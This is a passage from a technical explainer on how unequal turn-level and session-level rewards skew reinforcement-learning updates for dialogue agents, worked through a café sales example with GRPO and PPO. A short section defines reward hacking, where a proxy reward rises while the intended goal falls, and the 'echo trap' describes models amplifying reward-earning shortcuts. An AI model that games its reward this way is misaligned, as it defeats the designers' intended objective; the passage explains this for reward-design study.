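# Unbalanced session-level and turn-level rewards in reinforcement learning of dialogue agents

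## How dialogue agents are trained on rewards for turns and for whole sessions

A dialogue agent is a language model that holds a conversation over several exchanges in pursuit of a goal, such as selling a product, advising a caregiver or comforting someone in distress. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies, receives numerical scores (rewards) for them, and becomes more likely to produce replies like those that scored well. Many projects use both a turn-level reward, which scores a single reply, and a session-level reward, which scores the whole conversation once, usually at its end. The two can differ greatly in size and frequency, so when a developer simply adds them, one can overwhelm the other. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) named this problem gradient dominance, or dominance for short, in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals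 in Multi-turn RL*, a paper on sales agents.

Suppose a company wants an agent that phones café owners and sells them card terminals. The language model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next reply a probability based on the conversation so far. Each reply by the agent is a turn, and each whole call is a session, also called a trajectory, episode or rollout in papers.

### The training loop

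The company could let the agent practise on real café owners, but that would be slow, expensive and hard to repeat, and a half-trained agent would annoy customers. A second language model, the user simulator, therefore plays the owner. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write the exchange as two alternating draws:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

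The policy $\pi$ produces the agent's reply $y_t$ from the conversation so far, $H_t$. The simulator $u$ then produces the owner's answer $x_{t+1}$ from the same conversation, the new reply and a description $c$ of the situation. For the café, $c$ might describe an owner who is busy, wary of fees and already renting a terminal from a bank. The agent never sees $c$, so it has to find out these details by asking.

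One round of training then runs as follows.

1. The policy and the simulator hold a batch of calls. Each call ends when the owner agrees to buy, hangs up, or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
2. A scoring program, often with another language model as judge, gives every reply its turn-level reward and every call its session-level reward.
3. The training algorithm converts these rewards into advantages, numbers that express how much better or worse than expected a reply or a call turned out.
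4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that replies with positive advantages become more probable and replies with negative advantages less so. The adjusted policy makes the next batch of calls.

The simulator usually stays fixed while the agent trains, so its quality matters from the first call. Many developers prompt an ordinary assistant model to act as the customer. Phan and colleagues object that developers build assistants to be helpful and explicit, whereas real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative. An agent may therefore practise on simulated café owners who are easier to sell to than real ones. One remedy is to train the simulator too. *TRACER* (2026) first uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the simulator to reproduce what people wrote in real dialogues, then trains it with reinforcement learning.

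### Why designers want both rewards

Suppose the café agent earns a session-level reward of 10 if the owner agrees to buy and 0 otherwise. This reward measures what the company cares about, but it arrives only once per call, after perhaps a dozen replies, and doesn't show which replies won or lost the sale. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, attribute it to the long delay between actions and their effects on reward. The problem is worse early in training, when the agent might make a sale in only one call out of twenty. The other nineteen calls all score 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless call.

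Some qualities of a reply can be scored immediately. A few lines of code can count its words or compare it with earlier replies, and a judge model can rate its tone. The café agent gets up to 1 point for a reply close to thirty words long, and −2 for one that repeats an earlier reply. The agent gets these scores at every turn, and each score applies to a specific reply. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for turn-level feedback in agents that search the web too, because a good early query is crucial and an agent without such feedback cannot learn which queries contributed to a correct answer.

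Neither turn-level nor session-level rewards are enough on their own. A sales agent can be brief, varied and polite for twelve turns and still fail to make a sale, because rules about length or repetition don't measure persuasion. If the sale is the only reward, a successful call in which the agent repeats itself five times scores as well as a graceful one. Designers therefore want to use both kinds of reward.

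### Return, discounting and advantage

For example, an agent might give four replies in a sales call. The first two are fine, the third repeats the sales pitch, and the fourth offers a free trial, after which the owner buys. The turn-level rewards are 1, 1, −2 and 1. If the designer adds the session-level reward of 10 to the last turn, the rewards become 1, 1, −2 and 11.

The return from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the last turn $T$:

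$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ nothing shrinks, and the return from the first reply is 11. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the sale contributes $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ to the return of the first reply, and in a call of twelve replies it would contribute only about 3.1. Discounting therefore shifts the balance toward turn-level rewards, because a reply's own reward always counts in full while the sale counts for less the further away it is. A distant outcome depends on many things besides the present reply, which makes the estimate of the return noisy. Schulman and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as a way to reduce this variance, although it adds some bias. As a rule of thumb, rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away are effectively ignored. This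 threshold is ten steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The return by itself is a poor guide to the quality of a reply, since an eager owner may buy whatever the agent comes out with. What the update needs is a comparison with the usual outcome, and the advantage provides it:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$, the value, is the average return to expect from the conversation $s_t$ if the policy carries on as usual. $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the average return to expect once the agent has sent the particular reply $a_t$. The algorithm then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the average of

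$$\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

over all replies in the batch. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the reply more probable. The estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ determines by its sign whether the policy moves in that direction or the opposite one, and by its size how strongly. Nobody knows the true advantage, so every algorithm has to estimate it.

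### PPO: advantages from a learned prediction

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, called the value model or critic, predicts the remaining return from the conversation so far. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that followed.

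At each turn the algorithm first works out how far the prediction was off after one step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction, the reply improved the call's prospects and $\delta_t$ is positive. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper, then adds up these terms from the present turn onwards, with decreasing weights:

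$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, again between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum looks. For the café call, with $\gamma = 1$ and invented predictions:

| Reply | Reward | Predicted return before it | $\delta_t$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
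| 1. Opening question | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.75 | 7 |
| 2. Explains the fees | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 3. Repeats the pitch | −2 | 6 | −5 | −5 | −1 | 3 |
| 4. Offers a trial; owner buys | 11 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies entirely on the value model, so it is steady but wrong wherever the predictions are wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, it equals the actual return minus the prediction, which is right on average even with a bad value model, but noisy. In the third row, the same repetitive reply with the same rewards receives −5 at one setting and +3 at the other, so PPO would discourage the reply at −5 and reinforce it at +3.

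PPO takes several update steps on each batch of calls, and needs a brake so that these do not carry the policy too far. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a reply under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a reply with a positive advantage by more than 20% brings no further gain. Developers commonly also penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

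In practice the steps are often single tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole replies, so a reward at the end of a long call must be passed back through many steps. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, therefore run GAE twice. They first compute an advantage for each turn, then treat it as a reward at the end of that turn and compute advantages for the turn's tokens.

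### GRPO: advantages from a group of calls

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn accurate predictions for every token from a score that comes only at the end. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, gave these two reasons for dropping it. Their replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. For the café agent the group would be several calls to the same simulated owner. If $R_i$ is the total score of call $i$, its advantage is

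$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. This operation, normalisation, puts scores on a common scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because a call's advantage depends entirely on its peers, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

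GRPO in its basic form computes one advantage per call and gives it to every token of every reply. When there are turn-level rewards as well, the usual practice, according to Zeng and colleagues, is to add them to the session-level reward first and normalise the sum. Four calls to the same owner might come out like this:

| Call | Turn-level rewards | Sale | Total | Advantage of every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
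| A | 1, 1, −2, 1 | 10 | 11 | +1.63 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | −0.27 |
| C | 1, −2, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.09 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | −0.27 |

The repetitive third reply of call A gets +1.63, the same as the offer that closed the sale, so the update makes it more probable. All eight clean replies of calls B and D get −0.27 and become less probable. The turn-level rewards affect the update only through each call's total, which doesn't record which replies earned them. These errors may average out over many calls, provided that repetition is not correlated with sales. Applying the group mean to every later turn, as GRPO does, is a further approximation, because the mean estimates how well calls to this owner go from the opening, and by later turns the four conversations may have little in common.

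GRPO can also use the rewards of individual steps or turns. Shao and colleagues describe a version with a reward for each reasoning step. It normalises all the step rewards in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains a user simulator with another variant. This variant averages the turn rewards in each dialogue, computes the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the group, and uses them to normalise each turn's reward. A good turn in a poor dialogue can then receive a positive advantage, while the average advantage over a dialogue's turns still equals the ordinary GRPO advantage. If a dialogue has only one overall score, the method copies it to every turn, which is equivalent to plain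 GRPO.

### REINFORCE++: normalising over the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses no value model, but it takes the mean and standard deviation over the entire batch, typically a thousand or more samples from many different prompts. A second version of the algorithm first subtracts each group's mean and then normalises over the batch.

Hu and colleagues' practical objection to GRPO concerns groups in which all scores are nearly equal. Suppose none of the four calls ends in a sale, and three score 4 while the fourth scores 3.9 because one reply ran slightly long. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns this tenth of a point into an advantage of −1.73, larger in size than the +1.63 for the sale above. They write that the advantage explodes in such cases, which is a little strong because it cannot exceed 1.73 in either direction in a group of four. But a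 trivial difference does get as much weight as a sale. Normalising over the whole batch avoids this if its scores vary enough.

### Reward hacking and training collapse

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer meant it to encourage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as the case where optimising a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, leads to poor performance on the true one. Typically both rewards rise at first, and then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

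Training collapse is a sharp and lasting fall in the policy's performance during training, usually visible in the measured reward. It can happen when an update is so large that the policy loses abilities it already had. Schulman and colleagues call these "destructively large policy updates" in the PPO paper.

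## Working out which reward drives the update

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every score, so the policy learns only from differences between the calls in a group. A reward that is the same for every call in the group has no effect on the update, however large it is, while a small reward that varies between calls can have a large effect. In the café example, a sale is worth 10 points and a good reply is worth 1, but these sizes alone don't determine which reward drives the update.

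### Spread and size

Suppose the company adds a bonus of 100 points to every call. The four calls in the GRPO table above then total 111, 104, 101 and 104 instead of 11, 4, 1 and 4. The mean also rises by 100, so the advantages are still +1.63, −0.27, −1.09 and −0.27. If the bonus were the only reward, GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case. The group's rewards then contribute nothing to the update.

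The bonus for a sale acts like this constant whenever all calls in a group end the same way. Over many calls, the spread of the bonus depends on how often the agent sells. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has variance $p(1-p)$ at success rate $p$, which is largest at 50% (*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, 2026). A sale bonus of 10 points has a standard deviation of 5 when half the calls succeed, 4 when 20% do and 1.4 when 2% do. An agent that rarely sells therefore gets a much weaker signal from the bonus than one that sells on half its calls, even though the bonus is the same size.

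The spread of the turn-level rewards also changes. Once the agent has stopped repeating itself, the −2 penalty no longer differs between calls, so it stops affecting the update. The turn-level total depends on call length, so it can vary widely even if every reply is equally good. At 1 point per clean reply, a call with twelve replies earns 8 points more than a call with four, a difference nearly as large as the reward for a sale.

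Two rewards can also have similar averages but different spreads. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) scored English-to-Japanese translations for accuracy and readability. On literary texts translated by a small Llama model, the two scores averaged 0.62 and 0.69, but their standard deviations were 0.065 and 0.204. A designer who looked only at the averages would have expected the rewards to be balanced. However, these figures describe variation across different texts, while GRPO compares several translations of the same text, where the gap in spread might be larger or smaller.

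The spread of a reward affects how fast a policy can learn from it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the reward's variance to the power −1/3, so a reward with a thousandth of the variance has a bound ten times as high, even if it ranks every answer correctly. Multiplying a reward by $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$, so its units matter. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps, and it covers a single reward, so it is only suggestive for a sum of two. Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward can vary a lot for one model and hardly at all for another. A designer therefore has to measure the spread on calls made by the current policy.

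### A formula for influence

Ichihara and colleagues turned this into a formula. They measure the influence of a reward by its correlation with the advantage, a number between −1 and 1. At +1 the advantage rises and falls exactly with the reward, at 0 the two are unrelated, and a negative value means that calls with more of this reward tend to get lower advantages. Suppose GRPO adds several rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$ into a total and normalises the total. Their Theorem 1 gives the influence of reward $i$ as

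$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}, \qquad X_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ is the covariance of reward $i$ with the sum of the other rewards. Covariance is positive when two rewards tend to be high in the same calls and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

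The advantage is the total minus a constant, divided by a positive constant, and neither operation changes a correlation. The influence of a reward is therefore its correlation with the total. The covariance of $R_i$ with the total is its variance, $\sigma_i^2$, plus its covariance with everything else in the total, $X_i$. Dividing by the standard deviations of $R_i$ and the total gives the formula.

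It helps to split the result in two:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma} + \frac{X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

The term $\sigma_i/\sigma$ comes from the reward's own variation. The other term comes from its correlation with the other rewards, and it can be large even if the reward adds almost nothing to the total. Ichihara and colleagues describe influence in words as a ratio of standard deviations, which is right only when the rewards are uncorrelated and the other term is zero. The squared influences then add up to 1, so each square can serve as a reward's share of the variation in the advantage. In one of their examples, two uncorrelated artificial rewards both average 1 but have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula gives influences of 0.20 and 0.98, or shares of 4% and 96%.

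The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, whereas a real group may contain eight calls. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of a sum splits exactly into variances and covariances in any finite group, provided that all the statistics use the same calls and the same divisor. The formula is therefore exact for the group being measured, but a small group is not enough to tell whether its covariance would recur in other groups.

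### Eight calls to the same owner

Suppose the café agent makes eight calls to one simulated owner, and calls 4 and 6 end in a sale.

| Call | Turn-level total | Sale | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 10 | 15.5 | +1.66 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 | +1.79 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | −0.64 |
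| 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 | −0.51 |

The turn-level rewards account for 52 of the 72 points in the table and make up most of the reward in most calls, but their spread is negligible compared with that of the sale reward. The turn-level totals have a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 0.375, while the sale reward has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 18.75, fifty times as much.

The two sales fell in calls with below-average replies, so the covariance between the rewards is negative, −1.875. The variance of the total is $0.375 + 18.75 - 2 \times 1.875 = 15.375$, and its standard deviation is 3.921. The influences are

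$$\text{sale: } \frac{18.75 - 1.875}{3.921 \times 4.330} = 0.99, \qquad \text{turn-level: } \frac{0.375 - 1.875}{3.921 \times 0.6124} = -0.62$$

The advantage correlates almost perfectly with the sale and negatively with reply quality. Call 5 has the best replies but gets an advantage of −0.38, so the update makes them less probable. Call 4 has the worst replies and gets +1.66.

The turn-level rewards slightly raise the correlation between reply quality and the advantage, even though it is still −0.62 with them included. Splitting this figure as above gives +0.16 from the rewards' own variation and −0.78 from their association with the sale. If the company removed the turn-level rewards and trained on the sale alone, the correlation would be −0.71. Influence therefore shows what the update favours, and repeating the calculation without a reward shows how much of that is due to the reward.

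The negative sign may reflect a real conflict between sales and good replies, if blunt, repetitive calls do persuade this owner, or it may be luck. Two sales can fall among eight calls in 28 ways. With these turn-level totals, 11 of those placements make the influence of the turn-level rewards negative, 11 make it clearly positive, and 6 leave it at 0.14, the value for unrelated rewards. Two of the 28, or 7%, are as unfavourable as the one in the table. A single group therefore can't distinguish a real conflict from chance, so a designer needs to look at the covariance over many groups.

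If sales are unrelated to reply quality, chance associations between the two cancel out in the long run and leave a weak push in the right direction. That push takes many calls to detect, because a correlation of 0.14 is about as large as the typical chance error in a sample of fifty calls and stands out clearly only after a few hundred. The sale reward is useful for learning to sell, but most of it is noise for learning to write better replies.

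### Groups in which nobody buys

The balance reverses when no call in the group ends in a sale. If the owner turns the agent down in each of the same eight calls, the sale reward is 0 throughout and the turn-level rewards have an influence of exactly 1. The standard deviation of the total falls from 3.92 to 0.61, the standard deviation of the turn-level totals alone, and the advantages become +0.82, 0, −0.82, −1.63, +1.63, −0.82, 0 and +0.82. Call 5 goes from −0.38 to +1.63, and call 4 from +1.66 to −1.63.

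GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so these advantages are as large overall as those in the group with two sales. If the sale were the only reward, such a group would produce no update from the reward, as *SCOPE-RL* describes. Adding turn-level rewards lets the model learn from the group, but only about the quality of replies.

How often this happens follows from the sale rate. If each call ends in a sale with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $N$ calls contains no sale with probability $(1-p)^N$. For groups of eight this is $0.8^8$, or 17%, at a sale rate of 20%, and $0.98^8$, or 85%, at 2%. The probability that a group contains both successes and failures is

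$$1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$$

The last term matters for very good agents, because a group in which every call succeeds has no variation in the sale either.

The table below applies this to groups of eight. Its last column gives the average share of the variation in advantages that comes from turn-level rewards, assuming that turn-level totals always vary as much as in the example and are unrelated to sales.

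| Sale rate | Groups with no sale | Groups with only sales | Mixed groups | Share of turn-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0% | 15% | 86% |
| 5% | 66% | 0% | 34% | 67% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% | 3% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% | 57% | 45% |

The dominant reward therefore changes during training, even though the reward function stays the same. Early on, an agent that sells in 2% of its calls trains almost entirely on reply style. Once it sells in half of them, the sale reward drives nearly all of the update. When the agent becomes very successful, it trains mainly on reply style again. This fits the warning from Yang and colleagues that either kind of reward can overwhelm the other.

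The real share of groups without a sale is probably higher, since some owners are more likely to buy than others. Suppose half the owners buy in 40% of calls and the other half never buy. The overall sale rate is still 20%, but the share of groups without a sale rises from 17% to 51%, because calls to an owner who never buys can't produce a sale. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in mathematics, where a small model's few successes were concentrated on a few problems. Larger groups help, but at a sale rate of 2%, a group would need about 88 calls to bring the share without a sale back down to 17%.

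### Does the shared denominator suppress the turn-level signal?

The turn-level signal is weak when the session-level reward varies much more than the turn-level one, but dividing both by their combined standard deviation does not cause this, at least within a group. Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the division, which they say drives the turn-level signal towards zero, and this is a common explanation of why the session-level reward dominates.

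Call 4 shows why: its turn-level total is 1 point below the mean and its sale reward is 7.5 points above, so its score is 6.5 points above the mean. Dividing by 3.921 turns these contributions into −0.26 and +1.91. The sale's contribution is 7.5 times as large as the turn-level contribution both before and after the division, so the imbalance was already present when the rewards were summed.

*CorrGRPO*, by Hu and colleagues, proves that replacing GRPO's denominator while keeping the same sum of rewards doesn't change the direction of the gradient of a group's reward term. The replacement multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive factor, so the gradient is multiplied by that factor too. The clipping that GRPO takes from PPO doesn't affect this result, because it depends on the sign of an advantage and on how far the probability has moved, and a positive factor changes neither.

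Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Leaving out the division does not change each reward's influence either. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same correlation formula for Dr. GRPO, and in their experiments it too could neglect rewards with little variation. Changing the balance within a group requires changing the rewards' relative weights. Normalising each reward separately does this, so it may well help, though not for the reason usually given.

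The denominator matters when a batch combines several groups. In the group with two sales, one point of reply quality adds 0.26 to the advantage. In the group without a sale, it adds 1.63, about six times as much. *GDPO* (2026) illustrates this loss of scale with two answers that can each earn 0, 1 or 2 points. An answer that scores 2 points more than the other gets the same advantage as one that scores 1 point more.

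Under the assumptions of the table above, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a sale count, on average across a whole batch, for about 5 points of reply quality at a sale rate of 20% and only about 2 at a sale rate of 2%, although the designer set it to 10. With Dr. GRPO, it would count for 10 at any sale rate. At a sale rate of 2%, the turn-level rewards would account for about 18% of the variation under Dr. GRPO, compared with 86% under GRPO. The division therefore strengthens the turn-level rewards overall, contrary to the usual argument.

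The argument is partly right about the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. This penalty isn't divided by the group's standard deviation, so when a sale increases the standard deviation, the reward for good replies shrinks relative to the penalty, and the policy has less reason to change its style. Kim and Barke show how this balance works in a different setting, where hints make successful answers more frequent and so inflate the reward by a factor $\alpha$. This has the same effect as dividing the penalty's strength by $\alpha$. In their simulation, inflated rewards made the original objective rise until about step 70 and then fall, while deflated rewards left training stuck at a low level.

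### Telling unequal weight from noise

A weak turn-level signal can thus have two causes. The sum may give reply quality the wrong weight, or the weight may be right and the sales too erratic for the policy to learn much about replies from one batch. Kim and Barke offer a way to keep these apart. Let $g$ be the update that the designer intended, $u$ the average update that the method produces, and $\hat{u}$ the actual update from one batch. Then

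$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{u} - g\|^2 = (\alpha - 1)^2\|g\|^2 + \|r\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat{u} - u\|^2$$

Let $g$ be the intended update and $\hat{u}$ the update from one batch. The average update is $u = \alpha g + r$, where $r$ is perpendicular to $g$, so the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{u} - g\|^2 = (\alpha - 1)^2\|g\|^2 + \|r\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat{u} - u\|^2.$$

The first term measures how much too long or too short the average step is along $g$, the second measures how far it departs from the intended direction, and the third is the variance between batches. This identity was derived for training with hints, but it applies to any update because it relies only on geometry.

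For dialogue agents, a wrong relative weight between the rewards for sales and replies rotates the update and usually changes its length too. Changing the denominator within one group affects only the length. Chance differences in which calls end in a sale contribute to the variance.

More data removes variance but does not correct rotation, so the distinction matters in practice. In another simulation, Kim and Barke used answers worth 0.5 and answers worth 1, and made the sampling favour the lower-value ones. This raised the effective reward of a 0.5-point answer to 2.15 and lowered that of a 1-point answer to 0.46. They computed the gradients exactly, to eliminate noise, and made all steps equally long. The rotated training settled at a reward of 0.5, while the unrotated training went on to find the better answers. A company whose agent learns good replies too slowly might reasonably collect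 more calls per batch, but if the agent is learning the wrong trade-off, more calls will only make it learn that trade-off more reliably.

### When dominance is intended

Whether a weight is wrong depends on what the designer wants. At 10 points per sale and 1 per good reply, the company values a sale as much as ten good replies. In the eight calls above, the turn-level totals differ by at most 2 points, so a call with a sale always scores higher than one without. That may be right, because if the company would rather win the contract than sound elegant, the sale should have an influence close to 1.

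*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rewards for outcomes that people value from rewards that only hint at how to achieve them. A car that burns more fuel to avoid a crash trades one real goal against another, and the trade is worthwhile if the weights are correct. A reward for staying in the middle of the lane is only a hint, and a policy that pursues it at the expense of safety has gone wrong. The café agent has both kinds of reward. Few companies care whether a reply has thirty words, so they lose nothing if the sale overrides that rule. But repetition may annoy owners and damage the company's name, and the exchange rate should then reflect that harm.

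Knox and colleagues also propose a test of the exchange rate. Take a safe outcome $B$, and a gamble that leads either to a better outcome $C$ or to a worse one $A$. Then find the probability $p$ of the better outcome at which the reward function is indifferent between the two:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

where $G$ is the total reward. For the café, let $B$ be a call with four clean replies and no sale, worth 4 points. The gamble is a pushy script with three repetitive replies and one clean one, worth −5 without a sale and 5 with one. Solving $4 = 5p - 5(1-p)$ gives $p = 0.9$, so the pushy script pays only if it sells nine times out of ten. With a bonus of 100 the answer is 9%. A sales manager who has no opinion on whether the bonus should be 10 or 100 may well have one on whether to annoy ten owners to win one of them.

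Designers often don't check which reward drives the update. When Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, seven rated a drive that crashes halfway through higher than staying parked. The other two ranked these correctly, but all nine failed the test with gambles. None required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk teenager, though one was for a racing game. The designers described their process for eight of the papers, and in every case they had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

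Dialogue researchers faced the same question long before language models. In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) started with the usual reward of +20 for a successful dialogue and −1 for each turn, which makes a success worth twenty extra turns. They explain that the system ignores irritating behaviour, such as asking users to repeat themselves, if the success reward is too high, and offers unsuitable answers before it has found out what the user wants if the reward is too low. They tuned the success reward separately for six tasks, such as finding a restaurant or a laptop, choosing values from 14 to 47. The success rate rose in five of the six. For laptops it rose from 44.6% to 54.6%, with dialogues about one turn longer. For Cambridge restaurants, where they had lowered the reward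 to 14, it fell from 88.8% to 86.2%.

These results show that no single ratio suits every task, but they don't measure how much users value success relative to a shorter dialogue. Ultes and colleagues chose the weights by hand from curves of success rate and dialogue length, so the weights partly corrected for how easily the system learned. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed measuring users' priorities directly. Users complete tasks with a dialogue system and rate their satisfaction, and a linear regression estimates how much task success and drawbacks such as extra turns or misunderstandings contribute to the ratings. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) applied the method to a system that reads email over the phone, and suggested using the fitted formula as a source of rewards. The significant measures explained only 39% of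 the variance in satisfaction. Sales agents pose a further difficulty, because an owner can be satisfied with a call in which they bought nothing.

A company can also express all rewards in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. If a contract brings in 300 euros of profit and each repetitive reply costs an estimated 10 euros in lost goodwill, the ratio is 30 to 1 and needs no tuning. The goodwill estimate will be rough, but people in the company can at least debate it.

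Equal influence is therefore a poor goal in itself. Ichihara and colleagues, whose method aims for equal influence, acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when priorities are unequal, as with safety and style. One reward's dominance is unintended when it comes from something nobody chose, such as the units of a score, the number of turns in a call or a low sale rate. For example, GRPO can train a company's beginner agent at 2 to 1 even though the company chose 10 to 1. Even when the update keeps to the chosen rate, the agent may learn good replies slowly because sales are noisy. The remedy is then a less noisy estimate of the advantage, since giving replies a larger weight would change the trade-off the company chose.

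## Why an unbalanced reward makes training unstable

Training is unstable when results swing widely from one update to the next or end in collapse. An agent can train smoothly and still learn the wrong trade-off between sales and reply quality. An unbalanced reward can contribute to instability in several ways, but some have stronger evidence than others, and most of the evidence comes from games, household tasks and tool use. Yang and colleagues published training curves for sales agents, which are best read alongside the rest of their experiment.

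### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an early description of such a collapse in *RAGEN*. They trained small Qwen models with PPO and GRPO on four tasks: the gambling task Bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole, and the simulated shopping site WebShop. On Bandit and Sokoban, success rose at first and then collapsed. In Bandit, the model initially reasoned in varied ways about which option would pay more, but later repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues called this the echo trap and suggested that training had amplified shortcuts that happened to earn rewards, until the model stopped exploring. Bandit has only one turn, so this can happen without long interactions.

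The spread of rewards often shrank before performance fell, so it is worth logging as a warning sign. With PPO on FrozenLake, the standard deviation of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Wang and colleagues tried training only on the starting positions where outcomes varied most. Keeping the most variable 75% extended stable training on this task from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The benefit was modest with GRPO. Training on groups with nearly equal rewards thus seems to do harm, but these runs don't show how.

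### A sale credited to every reply

Suppose the café agent opens some calls with "Good morning" and others with "Hello", and no owner cares which. Basic GRPO gives every reply in a call the same advantage, so a sale makes that call's greeting more probable and a refusal makes it less probable. These changes cancel out over many calls but not within a single batch, so the probability of each greeting moves at random.

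Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, call this effect signal dilution. They define a turn as routine if the final return has the same probability distribution whichever action the agent picks there, and as critical otherwise. The decision density $\rho$ is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns. For a session with advantage $\hat{A}$, the update splits into two sums:

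$$\hat{g} = \hat{A}\sum_{\text{critical } t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \hat{A}\sum_{\text{routine } t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient terms from routine turns, such as greetings, sum to zero on average, because the advantage doesn't depend on which greeting the agent chooses, and making one greeting more probable makes the others less probable. But the variance of this sum grows in proportion to the number of routine turns. A perfect value model would remove this noise by giving each routine turn an advantage of exactly zero.

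Pernot and Retault compare the two methods by their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. If a session gets longer only through routine turns, while the number of critical turns stays fixed, then

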